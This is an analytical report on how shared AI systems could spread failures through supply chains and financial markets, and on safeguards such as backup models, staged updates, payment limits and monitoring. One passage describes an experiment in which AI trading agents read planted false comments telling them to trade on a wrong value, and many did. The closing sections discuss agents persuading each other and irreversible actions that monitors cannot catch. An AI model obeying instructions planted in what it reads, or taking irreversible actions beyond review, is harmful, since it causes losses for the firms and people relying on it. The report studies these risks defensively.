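A shared AI system can also make a second supplier useless. Suppose every link works 99% of the time. With two independent suppliers for each input, 99.98% of the firms five steps along the chain can produce. If the two suppliers use the same AI system and always fail together, each firm effectively has only one supplier per input, and the share drops to 54%.

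Firms' own choices can bring the network close to the threshold, because each firm considers only its own profit when it decides how much to spend on reliable suppliers. Elliott and colleagues show that this leaves the network at the threshold for a range of costs and profits. A planner who could set the reliability of every link would never leave it there, because spending a little more would bring a very large gain. Elliott and colleagues also find that abrupt collapses can still happen when firms differ, and that if one product is in this fragile state, every product that depends on it is fragile too.

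The model probably exaggerates how suddenly a real economy would fail, because real firms can draw on inventory or wait for a late delivery. Even in the model, the drop is much gentler in a five-step chain and disappears when firms need only one specially sourced input. The model is weaker evidence for any particular threshold than for the claim that a long record of harmless single failures is a poor guide to what happens when many links weaken together.

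### Evidence from disasters and a cyberattack

Natural disasters provide good evidence on how failures spread, because where they strike has little to do with how well local firms were run. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, found that disasters striking suppliers substantially reduced their customers' output, especially when the suppliers made specific inputs, which are hard to buy elsewhere. The customers also lost market value, and the losses spread to their other suppliers.

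Barrot and Sauvagnat wrote in a VoxEU summary that their results plausibly extend to other shocks at individual firms, such as strikes or management turnover. An AI failure at one supplier is a similar shock. An AI service is only partly a specific input, because several models can usually do the same task, although switching between them takes work.

The earthquake that struck eastern Japan in March 2011 shows how large such losses can become. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, found that disruption spread to the direct and indirect suppliers and customers of firms in the disaster area. They estimated that the earthquake and its aftermath reduced Japan's real GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. According to Elliott and Jackson, less than 0.1 points of this came from the disaster area itself, so more than three quarters of the loss arose elsewhere. Carvalho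 explained in an article by Jesus College, Cambridge, that the area's share of Japan's GDP was too small to explain the national slowdown.

An earlier version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that sales growth slowed at customers up to three links away in the supply chain when firms in the area closed for good. Firms with partners in the area also tended to form new business relationships, which is one way an economy recovers. The wider effects faded slowly over the following year. The estimate of 0.47 points comes from a model of the Japanese economy, so it depends on assumptions about how easily firms can replace inputs. It also reflects destroyed factories and equipment, which take far longer to restore than most AI services.

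The NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017 is closer to an AI failure because it spread through shared software. The attackers hid destructive code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code disabled computers at large international companies. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, call it the most damaging cyberattack in history. They found that its effects on the customers of the companies it hit amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

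The affected customers coped by using their cash reserves and borrowing more, mainly through existing bank credit lines. An October 2020 version of the paper by Crosignani and colleagues reports that this helped them maintain investment and employment. But the attack led to lasting changes in which firms traded with each other.

Gofman (2020), discussing the paper at a conference on financial stability, asked whether a cyberattack could threaten the whole system and described three ways it could spread. First, a firm that cannot operate buys and sells less. Second, it gives its customers less time to pay and asks its own suppliers for more. Third, its computers may infect those of its partners. An AI outage could spread in the first two ways, and the haulage company waiting for forty late payments is an example of the second. An AI agent that sends wrong orders or corrupted records to other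 firms' systems could cause something like the third.

Credit lines would be less useful if a thousand firms needed them in the same week. Each bank can lend to a few struggling customers, but it may not have enough cash to lend to all of them at once. Banks that use the same AI provider as their customers could also have trouble processing the loans. The recovery from NotPetya is therefore good evidence that firms can survive their suppliers' failures while most of the economy still works, but weaker evidence about a failure that affects banks and customers together.

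Comparisons between affected and unaffected firms can also overstate the national loss. If an affected firm loses $10 million in sales to an unaffected rival, the comparison shows a $20 million difference, although total output has not changed. Carvalho and colleagues needed a model of the whole economy to account for such effects. When all competitors fail together, no rival can take over the lost sales, so less of the loss is offset. Researchers also have few unaffected firms to use for comparison.

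### Why most outages leave little trace

Most AI outages have been short, and their costs are small relative to GDP. Even the CrowdStrike failure is estimated to have directly cost the largest American firms only about 0.02% of annual US GDP. Statistical agencies often revise quarterly growth figures by more than that.

Firms also make up for much of the work they miss. A bakery that cannot order flour for a day uses its stock, and an accountant who cannot file a tax return on Tuesday files it on Wednesday. The three-day outage in the GDP example would cost 0.25% of annual output, or about 1% of that quarter's output. If firms made up four fifths of the missed work within the same quarter, the loss would fall to about 0.2% of the quarter's output, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

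This is a strong argument against expecting outages that last hours to cause a crisis. An economy that loses a morning's invoice approvals will usually recover almost all of the output. GDP doesn't measure all of the harm, though, since a patient who waits an extra week for a scan may suffer without any change in that year's output.

The argument is much weaker for long outages. Suppose firms that depend on AI can keep working for two days by using inventory and postponing tasks, and then stop. If they produce 30% of the economy's output, in a three-day outage they would lose one day of production, or 0.08% of annual GDP. In an 18-day outage, the length of time customers were without Claude Fable 5 in 2026, they would lose 16 days, or 1.3%. The loss is sixteen times as large, although the outage is only six times as long. If the firms can work 10% above their normal rate afterwards, they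 would need ten days to make up the first loss and 160 days to make up the second.

Stockpiles may protect firms for even less time when an AI system fails than when goods run short. A factory can keep a month's supply of chips in a warehouse, but a firm cannot use AI to process invoices before they arrive. Firms can never make up some lost output, such as hotel rooms left empty overnight. Even where work can wait, firms catching up at the same time compete for the same lorries, temporary staff and computing capacity.

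These calculations also assume that firms cannot replace the missing service. When customers lost Claude Fable 5, other models were still available, so the economy lost far less than 1.3% of GDP. For a loss on that scale, the failure would have to affect the substitutes too, or the remaining providers would have to run out of capacity as firms switched to them. Firms would also have to have too few trained staff to do the work by hand. Most firms today still have enough, which is probably the best reason to expect little economic damage from an outage now. That reason will weaken as firms dismiss those workers or the workers lose practice.

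Some damage remains after the service returns. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models how a production shock can make firms default on their debts, which harms lenders and other producers. If the haulage company goes bankrupt while it waits for payment, restoring the invoice system doesn't bring it back. Its customers have to find another haulier, its workers have to find other jobs, and its fuel supplier may never be paid. A short outage can therefore cause a lasting loss if many firms have too little cash to survive a delay in payments.

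## Financial markets where AI agents act on the same signals

An investment fund can harm funds it has never dealt with, unlike a factory, whose shutdown harms the firms it trades with. When a fund sells shares, their price falls and everyone else who owns them loses money. Some of those owners may then have to sell too, which lowers the price again.

### How forced selling spreads

Suppose a hundred funds each own $100 million of the same shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money and $20 million of the fund's own. Each lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 20% of the shares' value. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. Each fund loses $2 million and has $18 million of its own money left, which allows it to hold only $90 million of shares. Its shares are now worth $98 million, so it has to sell $8 million of them.

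One fund could sell $8 million almost unnoticed, but the hundred funds together sell $800 million. If every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the price falls by another 0.8% and the funds have to sell again.

| Round | Fall in price | Loss per fund | Fund's own money left | Forced sales per fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the news) | 2% | $2 million | $18 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 0.8% | $0.72 million | $17.28 million | $2.88 million |
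| 3 | 0.29% | $0.25 million | $17.03 million | $1 million |

The price falls by about 3.2% in total. How far it falls depends on the market's depth, meaning how much investors can trade without moving the price. If the market were half as deep, so that $500 million of sales lowered the price by 1%, the total fall would be about 6.7%. As a rough rule, if each 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by a further g%, the total fall is the first fall divided by 1 − g. If g stays at 1 or above, the price keeps falling until other buyers step in or lenders relax their terms.

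Sharing an AI model could strengthen this loop in two ways. Funds that use the same model are more likely to own the same shares. If only ten of the hundred funds owned these shares, their first forced sales would lower the price by 0.08%. Funds that use the same model are also more likely to sell at the same moment, even if they have no debts.

### August 2007 and May 2010

Funds with similar portfolios seem to have gone through such a loop in August 2007. Quantitative long/short funds use statistical models to choose some shares to buy and others to bet against, so that movements of the whole market largely cancel out. Several of these funds suffered unprecedented losses in the week of 6 August. Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, attribute the losses to funds reducing their borrowing and selling similar portfolios. A fund that does this sells the shares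 it owns and buys back those it has bet against, which moves both sets of prices against every fund with the same positions.

Khandani and Lo inferred this without the funds' trading records. They simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares, and the results suggested that the selling began in July and continued until the end of the year. They also identified two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

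The market also seems to have become less deep just as the funds needed buyers. Khandani and Lo simulated the strategy of a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns a little on each trade. The strategy lost heavily that week but made money before and after it, which suggests that real market makers withdrew money starting on 8 August. Khandani and Lo call their explanations conjectures.

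In an earlier paper, Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, we would not expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. The funds' risk estimates were therefore probably wrong, perhaps because they ignored how many other funds held the same shares.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to Ross and colleagues. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published joint findings on 30 September, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

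The regulators wrote, in a passage that Financial Planning reproduced, that a mutual fund company began a large sale at 2:32 p.m., when markets were already volatile and buyers scarce. It was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the company's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

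Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If alarmed traders pass contracts back and forth, volume might rise from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000. A program set to sell 9% of volume would then sell 4,500 contracts a minute instead of 900, although no more investors want to own them than before.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of volume during the sale. The objection has some merit, but even a small share of volume can move the price a lot if few buyers remain. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, agreed in *Crash Cart* that there was no single cause. He pointed to worries about Europe and a shortage of buyers that afternoon, and added that traders who profit from price differences between markets had spread the disruption to other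 markets within minutes.

Neither case involved modern AI, but the losses of 2007 are the closer parallel to firms sharing an AI model, because many funds held similar positions for similar reasons. The 2010 crash began with one large seller, so it is better evidence of how fast automated trading can spread a fall in prices.

### Language models in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues tested whether AI traders would behave alike by giving seven language models 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. Buying an underpriced asset is a correct response, so they estimated how strongly each model's orders followed the gap and removed that part. They then measured how closely the remaining behaviour was correlated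 in each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Neither tests trading skill. In a regression, a pair's average capability and whether its models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs using MMLU-Pro, and 47.5% using Chatbot Arena. Because of this correlation, averaging the models' decisions could remove only about half of the variance in the remaining behaviour.

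Behaviour that remains after this correction may not be a mistake. Two good analysts would also respond alike to a price trend or a colleague's opinion. A weak model that answers partly at random would correlate less with any other model. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs.

Whether two models shared a provider made no clear difference to how correlated their behaviour was. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of this correlation. But their list of models suggests that only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect.

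In the second experiment, AI agents traded a single asset for 100 rounds alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. After each round, the price moved in proportion to the difference between total purchases and total sales. The researchers ran five simulations for each condition, using one AI model at a time.

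The price stayed closer to the true value as AI agents replaced more of the noise traders. When only AI agents traded, pricing errors were smallest with the models that responded most strongly to a wrong price.

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

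This result shows that similar behaviour can be useful when the shared information is right. But the agents received an estimate of the asset's true value, with some random error, while the noise traders ignored value. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether AI agents would price assets better than human analysts, who also study value.

In the third experiment, the shared information was wrong. In every round, every agent read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling the agent to trade on a lower estimate. With the true value at $120, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset at about $92 to $96. If the price was $100, it would sell, even though the asset was worth $20 more.

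In a market with only AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market with only noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value was 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 100% when the agents read eight ordinary comments that pointed in different directions. The price became more volatile as the share of AI agents rose, and false comments made this much worse for Haiku and Gemini.

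The experiment shows that the same agents can correct a price or distort it, depending on what they read. It probably overstates the danger in a real market, where traders read different sources, some check a claim before acting on it, and few receive the same false instruction a hundred times in a row. People also fall for shared false news. In 1814, a man in uniform brought word to Dover that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rose until the hoax was exposed (Danielsson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Ross and colleagues did not test human traders, so their results do not show that AI agents are easier to fool than people.

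This part of the experiment used only three simulations for each condition, on one simulated asset. Most of the models were small, and all were well behind the best available in September 2026. Each market used only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

The researchers' theory suggests that mixing model families would help only partly. Suppose 40% of the variance in agents' remaining behaviour comes from traits of their model family, 20% from influences on all agents and 40% from chance. The correlation is then 0.6 between agents of the same family and 0.2 between agents of different families. If a false report makes the variance from influences on all agents five times as large, the correlation between families rises to about 0.56. Firms that had bought different models would then lose much of the variety in their agents' behaviour.

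### A model of AI adoption and market depth

Meng and Chen's *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, the financial model described earlier in which human skill declines as firms rely on AI, also estimates how much AI could worsen extreme losses. Its main quantity is a coupling ratio:

r = φ ρ β / λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, and ρ measures how much their signals have in common. β measures how much a wrong price changes an asset's true value, for example because a company whose shares fall has to pay more to borrow. λ′ is the price impact, meaning how far an order of a given size moves the price. In the model, extreme losses grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), which has the same form as the rule for forced selling.

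| Quantity | Estimate | What the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 0.70 | The trend in how similar investors' holdings are |
| ρ | 0.60 | Returns of AI-using managers, which differed from each other 36% less than those of other managers |
| β | 0.28 | How long prices stay away from estimated values |

From these estimates, Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. A crash that would have cost investors 10% would cost them 11.8% to 15.4%.

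Meng and Chen studied the quarterly shareholding reports of American investment managers with at least $500 million, comparing the periods before and after late 2016, when deep learning began to spread in the industry. Average similarity between two managers rose from 0.089 to 0.100, on a scale where 0 means no shared holdings and 1 means the same holdings in identical proportions. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. Similarity reached 0.131 during the Covid crisis in mid-2020.

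These figures show that portfolios became slightly more alike, but they do not show that AI was the reason. If a few widely held technology companies grow faster than the rest of the market, every portfolio that includes them becomes more similar even if nobody trades. Meng and Chen used statistical methods to isolate the effect of AI and describe the result as suggestive rather than definitive. The comparison also ends in 2022, so it provides almost no evidence about trading by today's AI agents.

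The 18–54% range has weaker support than the rise in similarity. Meng and Chen infer φ from the similarity that AI is supposed to explain, not from a count of investors who use AI. They call β the least directly identified of their quantities, because prices can also stay away from estimated values while investors learn from new information.

The paper's treatment of λ′ is a more basic problem. With the paper's estimates, the numerator is about 0.12, so λ′ has to lie between about 0.34 and 0.78 to give the stated range. The paper defines λ as price impact, the inverse of market depth, and derives that λ falls as more investors use AI, because market makers can partly predict similar orders. By that definition, AI makes the market deeper, yet the paper describes the same change as a loss of depth that makes crashes worse. In the forced-selling example, a larger price impact makes the fall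 worse, but in the paper's formula it reduces r. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the 18–54% range is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

The spread of returns among funds fits the paper's account better. If funds fail together because they share signals, returns within the AI-using group should differ about as much in a crisis as in calm times. In crises they differed 1.08 times as much as in calm times, compared with 1.41 times for other managers. But the data cover few crises, and quarterly reports are too infrequent to establish who sold first on a given day. The paper's figures for price moves within each day of past crashes come from the model, not from trading records.

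Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, found that American banks earned higher returns when banks of similar size mentioned generative AI in their filings. He claims that the banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled". This is not evidence of joint failure, because banks could learn from each other's use of AI without their systems ever failing at the same time.

### Whether AI would make crises worse

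Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects AI to make financial crises faster and more severe. He argues that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, but care most about survival on the remaining day. When a shock hits, each firm has to decide whether to stay in the market or to run by selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. He says the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking, so an AI system may make that decision.

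A firm that sells before others in a crisis can avoid large losses. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest to sell and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively, according to Danielsson.

Suppose a bank loses $20 million if it stays while others run, $5 million if it runs along with them, $2 million if it runs alone and nothing if everybody stays. Running has the lower expected loss once the bank thinks the chance that the others will run is above about 12%. Banks that use different systems will estimate that chance differently, and some will stay, but if they all use the same system, their estimates may all pass 12% within seconds.

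AI systems can also influence each other through prices, without exchanging messages. When one system sells and the price falls, the others treat the fall as information. Danielsson thinks this could shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, too fast for authorities to help. He and the Bank of England both warn that AI systems are least reliable in rare, extreme events.

He also allows for the opposite outcome. If the AI systems judge that a shock is manageable, they may hold their assets or buy more, and so calm the market. He thinks a crisis is more likely when firms share a few models, but he does not measure how often such systems would join a run.

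In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, published a report also called *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. In it, Stephen Cecchetti and three colleagues list five sources of systemic risk: assets that firms cannot sell as fast as their lenders can withdraw money, exposure to the same shock, links between institutions, services without substitutes, and heavy borrowing. They judge that the use of similar models could worsen four of these, and that the difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five. They do not give the size of these effects, so an AI feature that affects two sources could be more dangerous than one that affects four.

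Cecchetti and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about these fears. Financial firms resembled each other before modern AI because their risk managers learned from the same textbooks and a few companies supplied most of their software. Flash crashes have so far done limited damage, since prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. The experts worry that AI could make parts of the financial system that are now slower react just as fast.

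Others expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues go too far in replying that this works only in perfect markets. AI agents improved prices in Ross and colleagues' second experiment, even though every imbalance between buyers and sellers moved the price. A more serious objection to the efficiency argument is that those agents had a nearly correct estimate of the asset's value, and in a crisis nobody may have one.

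Investors also have different mandates, so they may act differently on the same signal. A pension fund that will pay benefits for decades can buy shares that a fund with short-term loans has to sell. In the market Ross and colleagues studied, all agents began with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main influence common to all the agents. Real investors would reach these limits at different times.

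How much this helps depends on the amounts bought and sold. Suppose a pension fund without debts owns $100 million of the same shares as the hundred funds and keeps 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds. After the 2% fall, it would buy $0.8 million of shares to restore that balance. It would therefore take ten such pension funds to absorb the $8 million that each indebted fund has to sell. Pension funds and similar investors may well be large enough to do this, but many adjust their holdings only once a month or once a quarter, while AI traders could finish selling in minutes.

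## Safeguards by firms, AI providers, insurers and regulators

Most safeguards against shared AI failures give firms time to notice a fault, or another way to do the work until someone repairs it. Pension funds have similar leeway in a falling market, which they can steady because nothing forces them to sell that day. Few of the safeguards help with both outages and silent errors, and some are much less effective when many firms need them than when only one does.

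| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model from another provider | Outages, withdrawn models, some silent errors | Keeping two systems tested | Both providers share infrastructure or make the same mistake |
| Spare capacity at providers | Overload when customers switch | Idle computers | No provider gains by paying for it |
| Fixed model version | Updates that change a model's judgement | Later improvements and repairs | Faults outside the model |
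| Staged rollout across firms | Faulty updates | Delayed security fixes | Faults that take longer to find than the rollout lasts |
| Limits on size and speed | Losses at machine speed | Some valid work has to wait | Many small errors below the limit |
| Reversible actions | Silent errors | Slower payments and deliveries | Nobody checks before the action becomes final |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Long outages | Staff time | The remaining staff cannot do all the work |

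### A second provider and the room to use it

A firm with a second model in reserve can switch to it within minutes, provided that model can do the work. But if nobody has used the second model for a year, its instructions may not include the firm's current rules. The simplest remedy is to give it a little real work every day. If a firm that handles 2,000 invoices a day sends 5% of them to the second model, its staff will find most problems while they affect only 100 invoices a day.

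Suppose a safeguard costs a firm $50,000 a year and prevents 30 hours of interruption over that year. It is worth buying if each hour of interruption would cost the firm more than about $1,700. Many small firms lose less than that per hour, so they would reasonably go without it.

The British payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once. Its chief legal officer said this design keeps payments moving when one cloud provider has trouble, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Every cloud carries live work, so the company does not rely on an untested backup. This does not help if the software makes the same mistake in every cloud. Using a second AI model to check the first has a similar weakness, because models from different providers tend to err on the same cases.

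A backup provider is also useless if it has no spare capacity for new customers. For any two of three equal providers to take on the third's customers, each must normally run at no more than 67% of capacity. A provider that would otherwise run at 90% needs 35% more computers, and if computers make up half its costs, its prices have to rise by about 18%. It has little reason to pay for capacity that only its rivals' customers will need. Electricity grids have the same problem, so their operators have to keep enough reserve capacity to survive the loss of any one large component, and customers pay for it in their bills.

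Providers would need much less spare capacity if only urgent work moved during an outage. If a fifth of the failed provider's work cannot wait, each of the other two takes on an extra tenth of its normal load, so all three can normally run at about 91% of capacity. Someone has to decide in advance which work is urgent, because during an outage every customer will say theirs is. Providers could charge more for priority, but then a hedge fund might outbid a hospital.

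### Fixed versions and staggered updates

OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers call a dated version of a model, so a new release does not change the model they use. A firm can test the new version on its own invoices before it moves. The drawbacks are that the firm goes without improvements until then, and the provider has to keep old versions running on computers that could serve new ones.

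Staying on a fixed model version would not have protected a firm from Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025, which lay in the systems around the models. The version's training data also won't include tax rules introduced later. Providers eventually retire old versions, and if most of a thousand firms wait until the last week before the deadline to switch, those firms will still update at about the same time, only later.

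A provider can keep a faulty update from reaching all its customers at once by releasing it in stages. Suppose it gives the update to 250 of its 1,000 customers each week for four weeks. If someone finds a fault after five days, only the first 250 firms have used the update. But if the update fixes a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the other 750 firms stay exposed for one, two or three more weeks.

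| | Everyone at once | Over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the update in the first week | 1,000 | 250 |
| Firm-days on a faulty update, if found after five days | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Extra firm-days with an open security hole | 0 | 10,500 |

The better schedule depends on the update. Suppose 2% of updates have a fault that costs each affected firm $5,000 a day. Staggering then saves an average of $375,000 per update. If an ordinary improvement is worth $20 a day to each firm, delaying it costs $210,000, which is less than staggering saves. For the security fix, suppose each unprotected firm has a 0.1% chance per day of a break-in that costs $200,000. The delay then costs $2.1 million, so the provider should release the fix to everyone quickly.

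Urgent updates can be faulty, as CrowdStrike's was in July 2024. The company then began to release such updates in stages. An AI provider could send an urgent fix to 1% of customers for an hour, then to 10% for a few hours, and then to everyone on the same day. This would catch an update that crashes computers, but not one that causes an AI system to process a few invoices incorrectly. Keeping urgent fixes small and free of other changes reduces the risk of these less visible errors.

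Which firms get an update first also matters. If the first quarter of firms included all ten hauliers that carry a region's food, a faulty update could stop every delivery. If it included only two or three of them and the rest had 12% spare capacity, the region would still get between 78% and 90% of its food. The first group should span many industries and places but include few firms that could replace each other. Since no firm wants to go first every time, the provider would have to rotate the groups or offer a discount to those that go first.

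Staggering updates gives less protection against silent errors that take a long time to find. If a fault takes 20 working days to discover, all the firms have the update by then, and the average firm has used it for 12.5 days. That is only 37.5% less than the 20 days of use if every firm had received it on the first day.

But staggering can itself speed up discovery, because firms that have not yet received the update show what normal results look like. If the first 250 firms start rejecting 3.5% of their invoices while the other 750 still reject 3%, the difference should stand out within a day or two. A rush of unusual invoices at the end of the month would affect both groups and so be less likely to cause a false alarm. The comparison works only if the provider chooses the groups at random and someone collects the firms' rejection rates.

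### Limits and delays

A limit on automated payments caps how much a firm can lose before anyone notices a fault. If a bank lets a firm's AI system send at most $500,000 an hour, a fault that lasts three hours can misdirect at most $1.5 million. The limit has to be enforced outside the AI system, for example in the bank's software, so that a faulty model cannot raise it.

When Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, American brokers already had to have controls that blocked orders beyond what their capital could support. The rule was sound, but Knight had not fully implemented it. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm $12 million, partly because its controls did not block such orders.

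A tight limit on hourly payments delays valid ones on busy days, and a loose limit allows a larger loss. Neither stops a model that misjudges 0.5% of invoices, since the total sent each hour looks normal. A thousand firms that each accept a possible loss of $1.5 million could together lose $1.5 billion to one fault. If they all use the same threshold, a harmless surge, such as one before a tax deadline, could halt payments at all of them on the same afternoon. Firms could reduce this risk by setting different thresholds and by sending blocked payments to a person instead of stopping all work.

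A delay gives a firm time to cancel a wrong action. For example, the firm's bank could hold every payment for 24 hours and let the firm cancel it before it goes out. This causes little trouble for an invoice that is not due until next week, because the AI system can approve it a day earlier. It causes much more trouble for urgent payments, such as those for emergency repairs. A firm could therefore limit the hold to large payments and payments to new account numbers. The hold only helps if someone checks the payments before the bank releases them.

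### Keeping people able to do the work

If the AI system in the earlier example fails, the four remaining invoice clerks can process the 400 most urgent of each day's 2,000 invoices. The firm has to decide beforehand which suppliers would run out of cash or stop deliveries if it paid them late. This kind of plan works even when a thousand firms need it at once, because none of them has to hire anyone.

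A monthly practice day for the four clerks would cost about $12,000 a year at $250 per person per day. They should work without the AI system's notes and actually release some payments, to reveal missing information and expired bank permissions. The firm can also use the day to test the model by comparing its answers with the clerks' own. If the clerks judge 400 invoices without seeing the model's answers, and a fault makes the model misjudge 0.5% of such invoices, the batch has an 87% chance of containing at least one model error. A single error would be a reason to check further, but not proof that an update was faulty.

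Shelby proposes that firms rank their AI systems by how important each service is and how hard its model would be to replace, and write down a fallback in advance. A firm can use the ranking to decide where rehearsing the fallback is worth the money. A model that releases wages needs a fallback much more than a chatbot that drafts letters.

### Whether monitoring can stop the worst failures

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a shared model, and that monitoring cannot remove the risk of irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in a personal capacity and call the paper preliminary.

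To show the first point, they split each agent's losses into those from its own faults and those from a shock that hits every agent on the same model, such as a bad update. They then calculate the average loss per agent in the worst periods. For a large number of agents, this approaches

M p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the loss per agent from the shared shock, p is its probability in each period, 1 − τ is the share of periods that count as the worst, and μ is the average loss from an agent's own faults. The formula applies when the shock is no more frequent than those worst periods.

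In their example, a shared shock occurs in 3% of periods and makes each agent lose 1 unit. Agents' own faults add an average loss of 0.15. They measure the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of periods. The shock occurs in three fifths of those periods, so the average loss in them is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all periods. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared shock, the average loss in the worst periods falls towards 0.15 as the number of agents grows.

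Nagaraj and Lee's mathematics is sound, but their conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock hits everyone. It doesn't show how often such shocks happen. They describe all their numbers as illustrative and call estimating real ones the central open problem.

One recommended safeguard is to limit dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur. To estimate how much this would help, one can assume that agents are divided equally among models whose shocks are independent and equally likely.

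| Number of models | Average loss in the worst 5% of periods | Chance that every agent fails in a given period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 0.43 | Less than 0.0001% |

Moving from one model to two barely lowers the average loss from bad periods, because they become nearly twice as common but about half as severe. But it makes it much rarer for every agent to fail at once. The gains would be smaller with real models, because their failures are not independent.

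Nagaraj and Lee also examine faults that spread from one agent to another, for example through shared passwords. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out. If it compromises two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of all agents. Dividing the agents into eight groups with no connections between them limits an outbreak to about 10% of all agents, unless an attacker enters several groups at once. If agents can message each other, those channels need to be separated too. In one simulation, technical links alone were too weak to cause a large outbreak, but when agents could also persuade each other, an outbreak reached 31% of them.

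Their second claim concerns actions that nobody can undo, such as an irrevocable transfer or the deletion of a database without a backup. If such an action happens at an average rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over ten years is 18%. The formula does not include the number or speed of the monitors. Only prevention lowers Λ, for example by removing the agent's permission to make such transfers.

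This result depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. In the model, the action is instantaneous, so it has already happened by the time a monitor could see it. That is realistic for an agent that can send an instant payment on its own authority, but not for a payment that waits overnight for a clerk's approval. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review blocks a share q of such actions, their lower limit on the loss is multiplied by 1 − q.

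Suppose a monitor takes six hours on average to find and cancel a wrong payment, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so that some cases take minutes and others take days. The share of wrong payments it stops then depends on how long the bank holds each payment.

| Hold before the payment becomes final | Wrong payments stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 hour | 15% |
| 6 hours | 63% |
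| 24 hours | 98% |

Nagaraj and Lee would count the hold as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do. That makes their claim close to true by definition, since any arrangement that gives a monitor enough time no longer counts as mere monitoring. But the table also shows that the hold and the monitor each work only when combined with the other. A firm gains nothing by buying a better monitor if its agents can still make instant payments, or by holding payments for a day without checking them.

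Even with enough time, review can also fall short when too many suspicious actions come at once. In one simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined but could not examine everything during such surges, and about 660 irreversible failures per million sessions still got through. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible because a shared fault would send every firm's reviewers more cases on the same day.

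The claim also covers only the chance that at least one irreversible failure happens. Many shared faults would instead cause thousands of moderate losses, one after another. If a faulty model sends 5,000 irrevocable payments to the wrong accounts every day, monitoring cannot recover the first day's money, but stopping the model after one day instead of 20 prevents 95,000 further mistakes. An alarm at one firm can also lead the provider to suspend the model at the other 999 firms.

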